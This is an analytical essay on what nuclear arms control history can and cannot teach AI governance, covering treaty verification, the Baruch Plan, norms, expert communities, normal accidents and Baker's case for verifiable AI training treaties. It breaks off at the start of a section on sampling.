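# Lessons for AI governance from the history of nuclear arms control

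## The nuclear treaties and what counts as a lesson from them

Nuclear arms control is the body of treaties and institutions through which states limit the spread, number, and testing of nuclear weapons. Governments began negotiating in 1946, the year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In roughly the past decade, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have used this history to judge which international agreements on AI are possible. The "nuclear analogy" is the field's name for their comparison of AI with nuclear technology and the conclusions they draw from it about governing AI. The two best-known studies are Matthijs Maas's 2019 paper on arms control for military AI and Mauricio Baker's 2023 report on verification, which means collecting and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

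### Three families of treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Member states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons. A state declares its material and facilities, and inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. In 1997, six years after the discovery of a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, the agency's board approved a stricter model agreement that gives inspectors access beyond the declared sites (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

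In a second family of treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their own arsenals. Under SALT I (1972), the two sides agreed not to start building new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Each checked the other only by national technical means (its own satellites, radar and other remote sensors). The INF Treaty (1987) required both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to accept on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit facilities that an agreement covers. START I (1991) capped each side at 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. New START (2010) lowered the cap to 1,550 deployed warheads and combined simpler inspections with regular exchanges of data.

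The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the parties relied on national technical means to detect violations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extends the ban to all nuclear tests. A worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radiation-detecting stations already monitors for explosions, but the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody can yet use its provision for on-site inspections.

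Much of this structure is now gone or stalled. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, which left Washington and Moscow without a bilateral limit on long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) note in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). The NPT remains in force, but its five-yearly review conference ended in 2026 without consensus on a final document. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to a world of three nuclear peers. Anyone who cites nuclear arms control as a success for AI to copy therefore needs to specify which part of it they mean, and in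 which decade.

### From a treaty to a lesson

Most studies in this field rest on the same inference, whether or not the author spells it out:

1. Choose a case, such as a treaty, an institution or a failed negotiation.
2. Establish what caused the outcome.
3. State the conditions which that cause needed in order to operate.
4. Ask whether AI meets those conditions.

Washington and Moscow first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. They were able to agree on a narrower ban in 1963 because an explosion in the open air can be detected from abroad, so neither side had to let inspectors in. The agreement therefore depended on the forbidden act giving off a signal that crosses borders. Whether training a powerful AI model gives off a comparable signal is a technical question about chips, electricity and sensors, which archival research cannot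 answer. A study that draws a lesson for AI from the test ban can be wrong about either the historical cause or the engineering, even if it gets the other right.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how 43 works use nuclear history. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language writing that is mainly about AI and explicitly draws on the nuclear domain, then added works from the reference lists. Her definition of "nuclear" includes theories of deterrence and the Cold War arms race as well as the treaties. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendations about AI, and works that only argue for extending existing agreements or law to particular AI applications. Because a work had to derive recommendations from nuclear history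 to be included, the sample will contain few authors who think there are none to derive.

She sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. Some deal with the early years of a transformative technology. Toby Ord documents how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they reach powerful AI, since rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. Other works deal with international security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters a state from a solo bid for dominance. A large group deals with international institutions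 and agreements, and includes Baker's report and many proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The newest works deal with domestic safety regulation, and borrow a principle from the rules for nuclear power plants, that a developer must show its risks to be below a set threshold.

Hatz's central finding is a reply to people who dismiss the analogy because AI and nuclear weapons are so different. She argues that three common uses of it need no close similarity:

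- **Concepts.** Theories of deterrence and stability give researchers a precise vocabulary, including for the ways in which AI competition differs from the nuclear kind. One group of modellers combined the nuclear security dilemma with the economics of patent races, and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- **Warnings.** A failed nuclear policy can show what to avoid, and so can the discovery that a successful one would not work for AI.
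- **Wider policy options.** In the 1940s senior officials seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes equally drastic ideas for AI easier to raise today.

The claim is convincing when nuclear history is used to supply concepts or widen the range of options, but these uses prove little. A borrowed concept still needs an argument that it fits AI, and officials' past discussion of a radical plan shows only that such plans can be discussed. The claim is harder to defend for warnings. "This failed, so do not try it with AI" is a prediction, and it holds only if whatever caused the failure is also at work in AI, however much the two technologies differ in other ways. A warning therefore has to go through the same four steps as a recommendation.

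### One case, a few cases, or all of them

Researchers have tried three designs for identifying causes. The most common among historians is to study one case in depth. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) does this for the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. This design can show who knew what, when they knew it, and how they reasoned, but not how often the same thing would happen again.

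*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) instead compares nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and draws conditional lessons. If dangerous AI takes large resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that outsiders can monitor, governance like that used for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses great risks and is easy to get, the governance of genetic engineering may be the better model. For AI with minimal risks, governance like the Internet's would be enough. This is more useful than asking whether AI "is like" nuclear weapons, because it identifies the facts that would determine which model fits. But the four technologies differ in many respects at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the difference that mattered.

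The newest study design is to code many treaties and count how often particular features appear. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, and in April 2026 about sixty professionals, researchers and students spent two days applying it to questions of AI governance. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, starting with who does the inspecting. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. Under the INF Treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution in 47.4 per cent of cases,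 compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means were in bilateral treaties.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that a multilateral AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, relying mainly on continuous monitoring with site visits as a backstop. The case for an inspectorate is plausible, because hundreds of states cannot easily organise visits to one another, but the figures support it less strongly than they appear to. If the 99 mechanisms divide fully into bilateral and multilateral, the published percentages fit only one split, in which 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones are institutional. The tenfold difference then depends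 on only three bilateral cases, and one more would cut it to about sevenfold. The mechanisms are also not independent, since a treaty contributes several and many of the bilateral treaties bind the same two countries. Finally, institutional mechanisms make up slightly under half of the multilateral total, which is an odd basis for calling institutional inspectors the strong precedent among multilateral treaties.

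*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification, using 31 agreements from the same database. It scores each agreement from 0 to 100 on six variables, including the number of mechanisms, the permitted depth of inspections, and whether inspections start automatically. START I scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers some of the most dangerous weapons, scored 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which the paper classes as lower-risk, scored 36.47.

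Wan and colleagues attribute such outliers to the politics of the negotiations, and the high scores of the US-Soviet treaties to symmetry, since both sides had the same incentive to demand rigorous checks and the same capability. This explanation may well be right, but the scores do not test it, because political conditions are not among the six variables. They also chose the weights themselves, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, though they provide a tool for trying other weights. The scores measure the checks that negotiators wrote into a treaty, not whether anyone was caught cheating.

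The results also depend partly on the choice of sample. Schwab, in another study from the same event, kept only agreements from 1963 onwards that the United States, Russia or China had signed, because she judged that these powers matter most for AI. That is reasonable, but any pattern she found would be about great powers. A deeper limit of all three studies is that a database of treaties contains only negotiations that succeeded. It can help someone design an agreement that is already in prospect, but without failures for comparison it cannot show what makes agreement possible in the first place. To learn that, researchers have to study failed negotiations, and the one they study most is the Baruch Plan.

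### The Baruch Plan, read two ways

In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the UN. Baruch revised the report's plan to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, threaten violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," and begin with a survey of Soviet resources. He presented it in June. Within days the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead to ban atomic bombs, destroy all existing ones within three months, and keep the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood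 as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

People have long drawn lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan, though it is difficult to agree on why it failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for the US Congress, presented the reasons for the failure as lessons for the coming SALT II talks.

Zaidi and Dafoe stress secrecy, domestic politics and the emerging Cold War. Because the bomb was secret until August 1945, serious thinking about controlling it started late. Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that a careless government might give away. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Scientists who favoured international control put much of their effort into a domestic fight over who should run atomic energy. The United States and the Soviet Union were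 also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and news broke of a Soviet spy ring. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", and they doubt that cleverer policymaking would have prevented it.

Benjamin Boudreaux and co-authors at the research organisation RAND, whose 2025 report Hatz summarises, emphasise a different explanation. They think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. They conclude that an AI proposal that locks in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals.

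The two accounts barely conflict on the facts. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the plan's timetable, since the Americans could have collected the survey of Soviet resources and then walked away, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained at the time that Washington was asking the Soviets to show the only two cards they held. The accounts disagree about whether a more even-handed plan would have succeeded. The evidence suggests that it probably would not have. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given the project up. But that is one diplomat's recollection. Zaidi and Dafoe also list equal military power among the few changes that might have made a bargain possible, which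 gives the RAND reading some support.

Nobody can answer the question from the outcome alone, because the plan failed only once, with all the suspected causes present. If several of them were each enough to make it fail, removing any one would have changed nothing, and the failure doesn't show which to worry about in a negotiation over AI. The surviving record makes the question harder to answer. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historical work on the Soviet side is scarce and that they rely mainly on American history. Such sources would make American secrecy and domestic politics prominent, while the RAND reading depends on how the plan looked from Moscow, where the evidence is thinnest.

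Zaidi and Dafoe propose treating the outcome as weak evidence and studying the mechanisms inside the episode, such as how officials formed their beliefs and responded to new information. One mechanism they identify is the problem of stages. Disarmament has to happen in some order, every order favours one side, and the two sides may disagree about how large the advantage is. Researchers can look for mechanisms like this in other negotiations, so they don't have to rely on a single case.

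Boudreaux and co-authors contrast the Baruch Plan with a second case, the NPT, which in their view became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. The contrast supports their argument, but it also shows that unequal terms don't always make a plan fail. The NPT has lasted since 1970 even though it gives one set of duties to states that have nuclear weapons and another to everyone else. The narrower lesson that fits both cases is that a plan fails when the disadvantage falls on a state able to build the technology anyway, as the Soviet Union was in 1946.

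## Norms, expert communities and accidents: Maas on military AI

In the late 2010s many observers expected an unstoppable arms race in military AI. In response, Maas (2019) drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* The first two are hopeful. Norms that states build into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised communities of experts can bring about arms control. The third is that many military AI systems will remain vulnerable to accidents that no amount of care can prevent, so promises of "meaningful human control" (roughly, that a person exercises real judgement over the use of force) are largely inadequate. An earlier version from 2018 had only the two hopeful lessons.

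### Why so few states built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. About thirty states have explored a weapons programme, and most of them stopped, including South Africa, which dismantled six finished bombs.

Maas gives part of the credit to norms. The political scientist Scott Sagan described in 1996 how this can work. When France tested its first bomb in 1960, nuclear weapons were a sign of great-power status. By the early 1990s, when Ukraine had to decide what to do with the Soviet weapons on its soil, the NPT had changed what earned a state respect. Keeping the weapons would have made Ukraine an outcast, and it gave them up.

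Security guarantees and technical difficulty are the obvious rival explanations to norms. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection, and South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s under American pressure that put this protection in doubt. Libya spent years buying centrifuge parts on the black market and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up in 2003. Sweden is a better case for norms, since it was neutral, technically able and well into design work when it turned away from the bomb in the 1960s, although cost and the competing needs of its conventional forces also influenced the decision.

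Statistical work leaves some room for all three explanations. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that security threats and technical capacity also mattered, and that the treaty had not deterred proliferation globally. States that never wanted a bomb may simply have been more likely to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to pursue a bomb. This is decent evidence for the treaty's effect but weaker evidence for the effect of norms, because the NPT also brings inspections. Maas's claim that institutionalised norms "can counter or slow" proliferation is about as strong as this evidence allows.

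The hope for AI is that states will come to see certain military uses as disreputable. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the norms behind the nuclear taboo could also help to stigmatise unethical AI practices. But how far the lesson carries over depends on why so few states built the bomb. If the main reason was that enriching uranium is hard, norms will have to play a much larger part in restraining AI, because finished software is easy to copy. There is also no obvious AI equivalent of the American nuclear umbrella. And states may find military AI harder to renounce than the bomb, because armies can use AI every day but would probably never fire a nuclear weapon.

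The early signs for a norm are mixed. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's 2025 book, Chesterman (2026) points out that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. Even a norm written into a treaty may lack oversight. An Uppsala University (2026) survey of eighty years of arms control found that nearly 40 per cent of agreements have none.

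### Scientists, strategists and missile defence

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and influence what governments do about it. The standard nuclear example is the group behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. Maas draws here on a 1992 study by the political scientist Emanuel Adler.

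Around 1960 American academics and government advisers, many of them at Harvard, MIT and RAND, developed a new idea of what arms control was for. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic statement of it in a 1961 book, which Péczeli (2024) revisits in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*. They argued that enemies could remain enemies and still cooperate to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. This idea had the odd implication that if each side is safe because it can retaliate, a shield against missiles threatens the other side's safety. The other side will build more missiles to get through it. In a crisis, the side with the shield might be tempted to strike first and rely on the shield to stop any missiles that survived.

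Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, heard the argument from his advisers. Soviet scientists heard it through the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs had met since 1957, and through a smaller Soviet-American study group. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it to a sceptical Soviet delegation at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. When McNamara put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and offence was not. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each side to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

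On this account, experts matter because a government cannot pursue its interests until it has decided how a new weapon affects them. If experts explain those effects to both governments in the same terms, the two sides can consider a bargain.

But Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech explaining why missile defence would feed the arms race, but also announced that the United States would build a limited system anyway. Moscow agreed to talks the following year, perhaps more because it feared competing with American technology than because it was persuaded by American theory. Missile defence was also expensive and easy to fool with decoys, as the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained to the public in 1968.

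Many of the scientists who opposed missile defence also wanted to stop missiles with several independently aimed warheads, in the same years and with the same access to government. They failed, and SALT I did not restrict such warheads. The warheads worked well and the United States was ahead, while missile defence worked badly. So the experts seem to have tipped the decision to limit missile defence when the military case for building it was already weak. That is still a substantial influence, but a smaller one than "experts can bring about arms control" suggests. The limits were also not permanent, since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

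Chesterman dates the expert community's efforts on military AI to about 2009, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control was set up. Four years later a UN Special Rapporteur urged states to put autonomous weapons on hold. More recently, AI researchers have argued that their own field must lead arms control research, because arms control needs a technical definition of what makes a military system destabilising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a February 2026 roundtable in Washington on what the AI field can learn from the nuclear age. Some also call for arms control that anticipates the technology and sets limits before armies come to depend on it. The ABM Treaty is a fair precedent, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had yet built a nationwide missile defence.

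Chesterman doubts that experts can do this without a disaster. He argues that major institutional change takes a crisis, citing the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, and the IAEA, which followed Hiroshima. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, similarly stress that arms control won support once people grasped the scale of the threat. The ABM Treaty is only a partial counterexample. No catastrophe came just before it, but everyone involved remembered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

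More than ten years passed between the first arguments and a signature, and Chesterman suspects the world will not have that long with AI. He also notes that much of the expertise is now in a few private companies. McNamara's advisers, by contrast, mostly worked for universities or the government. An AI researcher who tells a government which systems are dangerous may work for a company that sells them.

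### Normal accidents and human control

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It concerns systems with two properties:

- **Interactive complexity.** The parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot observe directly or foresee, so that when something fails it is unclear what has failed.
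- **Tight coupling.** There is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one spreads to the next before anyone can step in.

In a system with both, Perrow argued, some small faults will eventually combine into a large accident, however careful the staff are.

American nuclear forces have had many near misses. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles coming from Soviet submarines, and then more. Duty officers telephoned the warning centre in Colorado, whose satellites and radars showed nothing. Meanwhile, bomber crews had started their engines. Investigators traced the alarm to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. The warning centre constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages formatted as attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos.

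The complexity came from a link between a test routine, itself a safety measure, and an attack display. Nobody had thought of that link as a hazard. The coupling came from the short flight time of a submarine-launched missile, perhaps ten minutes, which forced crews to react before anyone knew whether the warning was real. But the coupling was not complete, because people had a few minutes and used them to consult a separate set of sensors.

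Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that military AI is likely to be worse on both counts. Machine-learning systems are opaque even to their builders, and no test can cover every situation in which they will be used. The Air Force could learn from the 1980 alarm, but with AI it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. Extra monitors and fail-safes add parts that can themselves fail. People also come to trust automation. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft even though human operators were nominally in charge. In a fight between two automated forces, errors could escalate faster than anyone can follow, as they have in stock market "flash crashes". Lushenko, Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add drift, in which a system's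 behaviour shifts as conditions in the field depart from its training data.

Maas accepts that a human check works reasonably well when a decision isn't urgent, and that accidents are easier to manage where everyone involved wants safety and will share what went wrong. He thinks neither condition holds in battle.

A rival school of research is more optimistic. In the 1980s and 1990s, as AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) recounts, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous systems, such as aircraft carriers, with very few errors. Constant training, backups and a habit of treating small mistakes as warnings seemed to explain the low error rate. Sagan tested the two theories against each other in a 1993 book on American nuclear forces. He had expected the optimists' theory to do well, but found a long series of close calls. The optimists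 can still reply that none of these led to a launch.

The history cannot settle this, partly because Perrow calls accidents inevitable without giving a rate. They could happen every year or every thousand years, and a government needs to know which to decide whether human control is good enough. Maas has a better reply to the optimists, which is that a carrier crew becomes reliable by practising the same operations thousands of times, but nobody can rehearse with the enemy's software.

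Diplomats have concentrated on the launch decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that most initiatives on AI and nuclear weapons also focus on this decision. In 2026 the debate has shifted to what happens before it. The essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could each push human leaders towards war. If so, a state can keep its promise of human control and still fight a war over a false alarm. The officers of 1980 had authority over their weapons, but they avoided disaster because they had time and a second source of information.

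*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Militaries would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. This might stop a normal accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it would not prevent such accidents.

### Other weapons

Maas's evidence comes from one unusual weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at attempts to restrain many weapons, from the medieval crossbow onwards, including failed attempts. They returned to the question in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They argue that success depends on desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate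 effects and the danger of upsetting the international order. Feasibility depends on whether states can be clear about what they are giving up, comply, and check on one another, and on how many of them have to join.

The ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 1995, has held. The weapon was horrible, armies could manage without it, and the rule was simple. Interwar treaties required submarines to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, which would have taken away most of their advantage, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Explanations of this kind are prone to hindsight, because any weapon that states gave up can later be judged to have had little value. In the submarine case, at least, the military value was clear from the First World War, before anyone signed.

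The wider set of cases supports Maas on norms, because revulsion does contribute to restraint. It also extends his lesson about accidents in a way his summary of it doesn't emphasise. Accident risk is a reason to want arms control, since a weapon that might start a war by mistake is destabilising, but accidents can also destroy restraint. Britain and Germany at first held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint soon collapsed. A norm against some use of military AI would face the same danger, especially if Maas is right about how often such systems will fail.

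The same cases show the limits of Maas's two hopeful lessons. Norms and expert arguments can make arms control more desirable by persuading a government that a weapon is shameful or dangerous to its owner, but they do much less to make it feasible. Feasibility looks like the weakest part of the case for controlling military AI, because an armed drone that waits for a human order may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably out of reach but that narrower agreements may be possible. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject even those because they expect China to cheat. The strength of that objection depends largely on how much cheating the other side could detect.

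## Verification: Baker's case that AI treaties could be checked

How much cheating a rival could detect is the subject of Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which he wrote mostly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He considers only rules on training AI models with thousands of specialised chips, such as a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set score on a test of hacking ability. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips, for example a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. His argument has three premises:

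1. In each family of nuclear treaties, the strongest verification system has had no known major failure.
2. Checking rules on large-scale training through the chips would mainly meet three obstacles: secrecy, cost and missing legal precedent.
3. With preparation, each obstacle would shrink to one that was manageable in the nuclear case.

Baker calls a challenge "manageable" if a nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater one, and states adopted that system anyway and it worked. He asks engineers to develop ways to check chips without exposing private data, creating security holes or costing too much. He asks governments to set up an early, incomplete verification system with flexible legal powers, so that they can extend it quickly when the political will appears. He calls these tasks "tall orders". He argues that verification need not prevent a treaty, but does not argue that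 states will want one.

### What inspectors caught and what they missed

The IAEA's ordinary safeguards agreements, in use since the early 1970s, cover the facilities a state declares and have worked well there. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material (8 kilograms of plutonium, for instance) from a facility under such an agreement.

Elsewhere, the IAEA failed to notice secret facilities that Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built while under ordinary safeguards. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Baker counts seven states that pursued a bomb while they were non-nuclear members of the NPT. Routine inspections raised the alarm about only one, North Korea, which had separated more plutonium than it admitted. None of the seven got a bomb while still in the treaty.

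Iraq was the worst embarrassment, because part of its programme ran in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The world found out in 1991 only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The negotiators who designed the agreements had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle of their own, and that governments would never let inspectors roam.

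After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, states negotiated a stricter model agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. It requires states to report more, including factories that make centrifuges, and lets inspectors seek access to almost any location and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Baker considers it the strongest form of nuclear safeguards, but states can choose whether to join.

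The test-ban sensor network, with about 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Among the treaties between Washington and Moscow that had extensive inspections, Baker found one allegation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. The accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile, but two years before it finished testing, and Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough. His verdict is reasonable, but the case is weak evidence of how well inspections work, because those under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001 and satellites, radar and spies presumably detected the missile.

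### Iran since 2023

Iran is the only country known to have seriously tested the Additional Protocol, which it applied from 2016 until early 2021. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared locations there and took samples that contained man-made uranium particles (IAEA, 2025). In May 2025, the agency reported its conclusion that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had kept material or contaminated equipment from it at one site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018 (The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). Iran's Permanent Mission replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes.

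The protocol worked here, but inspectors did not reach the sites until more than fifteen years after the programme had ended. Iran kept what remained of the programme at Turquzabad for about two years while the protocol applied, and inspectors went there only after Israel's prime minister pointed out the site at the United Nations.

Then inspections broke down altogether. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency before the end of the month. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). In November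 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, also remains unaccounted for (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

None of this counts as a missed violation in Baker's sense. Iran had stopped applying the protocol, and it is openly keeping inspectors out. But a tally of detections leaves out how easily a government can end inspections and how quickly inspectors then lose track of what they had verified.

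The bombing also matters for premise 3. Baker treats the disclosure of data centre locations as manageable, because nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear facilities are. Israel and the United States have now bombed facilities that Iran had declared. They would probably have known where to aim anyway, but the example will make governments warier of listing their data centres for a rival.

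### How much a clean record proves

Premise 1 is true as far as anyone knows, but it rests on very few cases. The longest run is six detections out of six, all of North Korean nuclear tests, which North Korea announced. Even a network that detected only 61 per cent of explosions would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching six in a row. The physics of seismic waves is a better reason to trust the sensor network than its record is. The detection of a single Russian missile is almost no evidence of how many such missiles the same monitoring would catch.

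Baker suggests that the shortage of attempts to cheat is some evidence that verification works, since states may have held back because they expected to be caught. But attempts would also be rare if few states wanted to cheat. A government planning a secret plant can decline the Additional Protocol, and even among the 132 states that had accepted it by 2021, the agency was still checking 60 for undeclared activities.

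A nuclear programme that stayed secret would not appear in the historical record. Baker admits this but offers two reasons to think few such programmes exist. A bomb can't deter or impress anyone until others know about it, so most successful programmes become public. New leaders also tend to reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa. The first reason is much weaker for AI, because a state could use a secretly trained model for hacking or weapons research for years and gain nothing by announcing it.

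A more serious problem is that Baker's clean record comes from the strongest verification systems, which states built after weaker ones had disappointed them. An AI treaty would start with a first attempt, and its closest precedent is the ordinary safeguards agreement, which missed most of the secret programmes it faced. Baker's second preparation addresses this by aiming to make the first system easy to improve. That is sensible advice, but it also means that the clean record describes what AI verification might achieve after some failures.

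### Counting warheads under a cover

Baker first takes up the obstacle of secrecy, and New START shows one way to get around it. A missile can carry several warheads, so to check the treaty's cap on warheads, an American inspector had to count those on a Russian missile without learning how Russia designs them. The Russians opened the front of the missile but laid a soft cover over what was inside. The inspector could count the shapes under the cover and compare the total with the number Russia had declared. Russian inspectors did the same in the United States.

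For chips, the counterpart would be a device that examines a record of what the chips did and reports only whether they complied with the rule. The inspector would learn whether a training run stayed within the agreed limit without seeing the model, the data or the code.

The comparison shows what such a device has to achieve, but it makes the job look easier than it is. An inspector can see that a cover is only a cover and that a warhead under it leaves a bump, but nothing on the outside of a chip shows what it is computing. The inspector has to trust that the device reports accurately, the operator has to trust that it does not leak secrets, and neither can check by looking. Baker himself notes that nuclear arms control has no obvious analogue to verification through software or hardware, so his first preparation requires engineers to build something that history cannot show to be possible.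 If the device works, though, states may well tolerate foreign inspectors near their secrets, because they have done so before.

### Sampling, and what it cannot find

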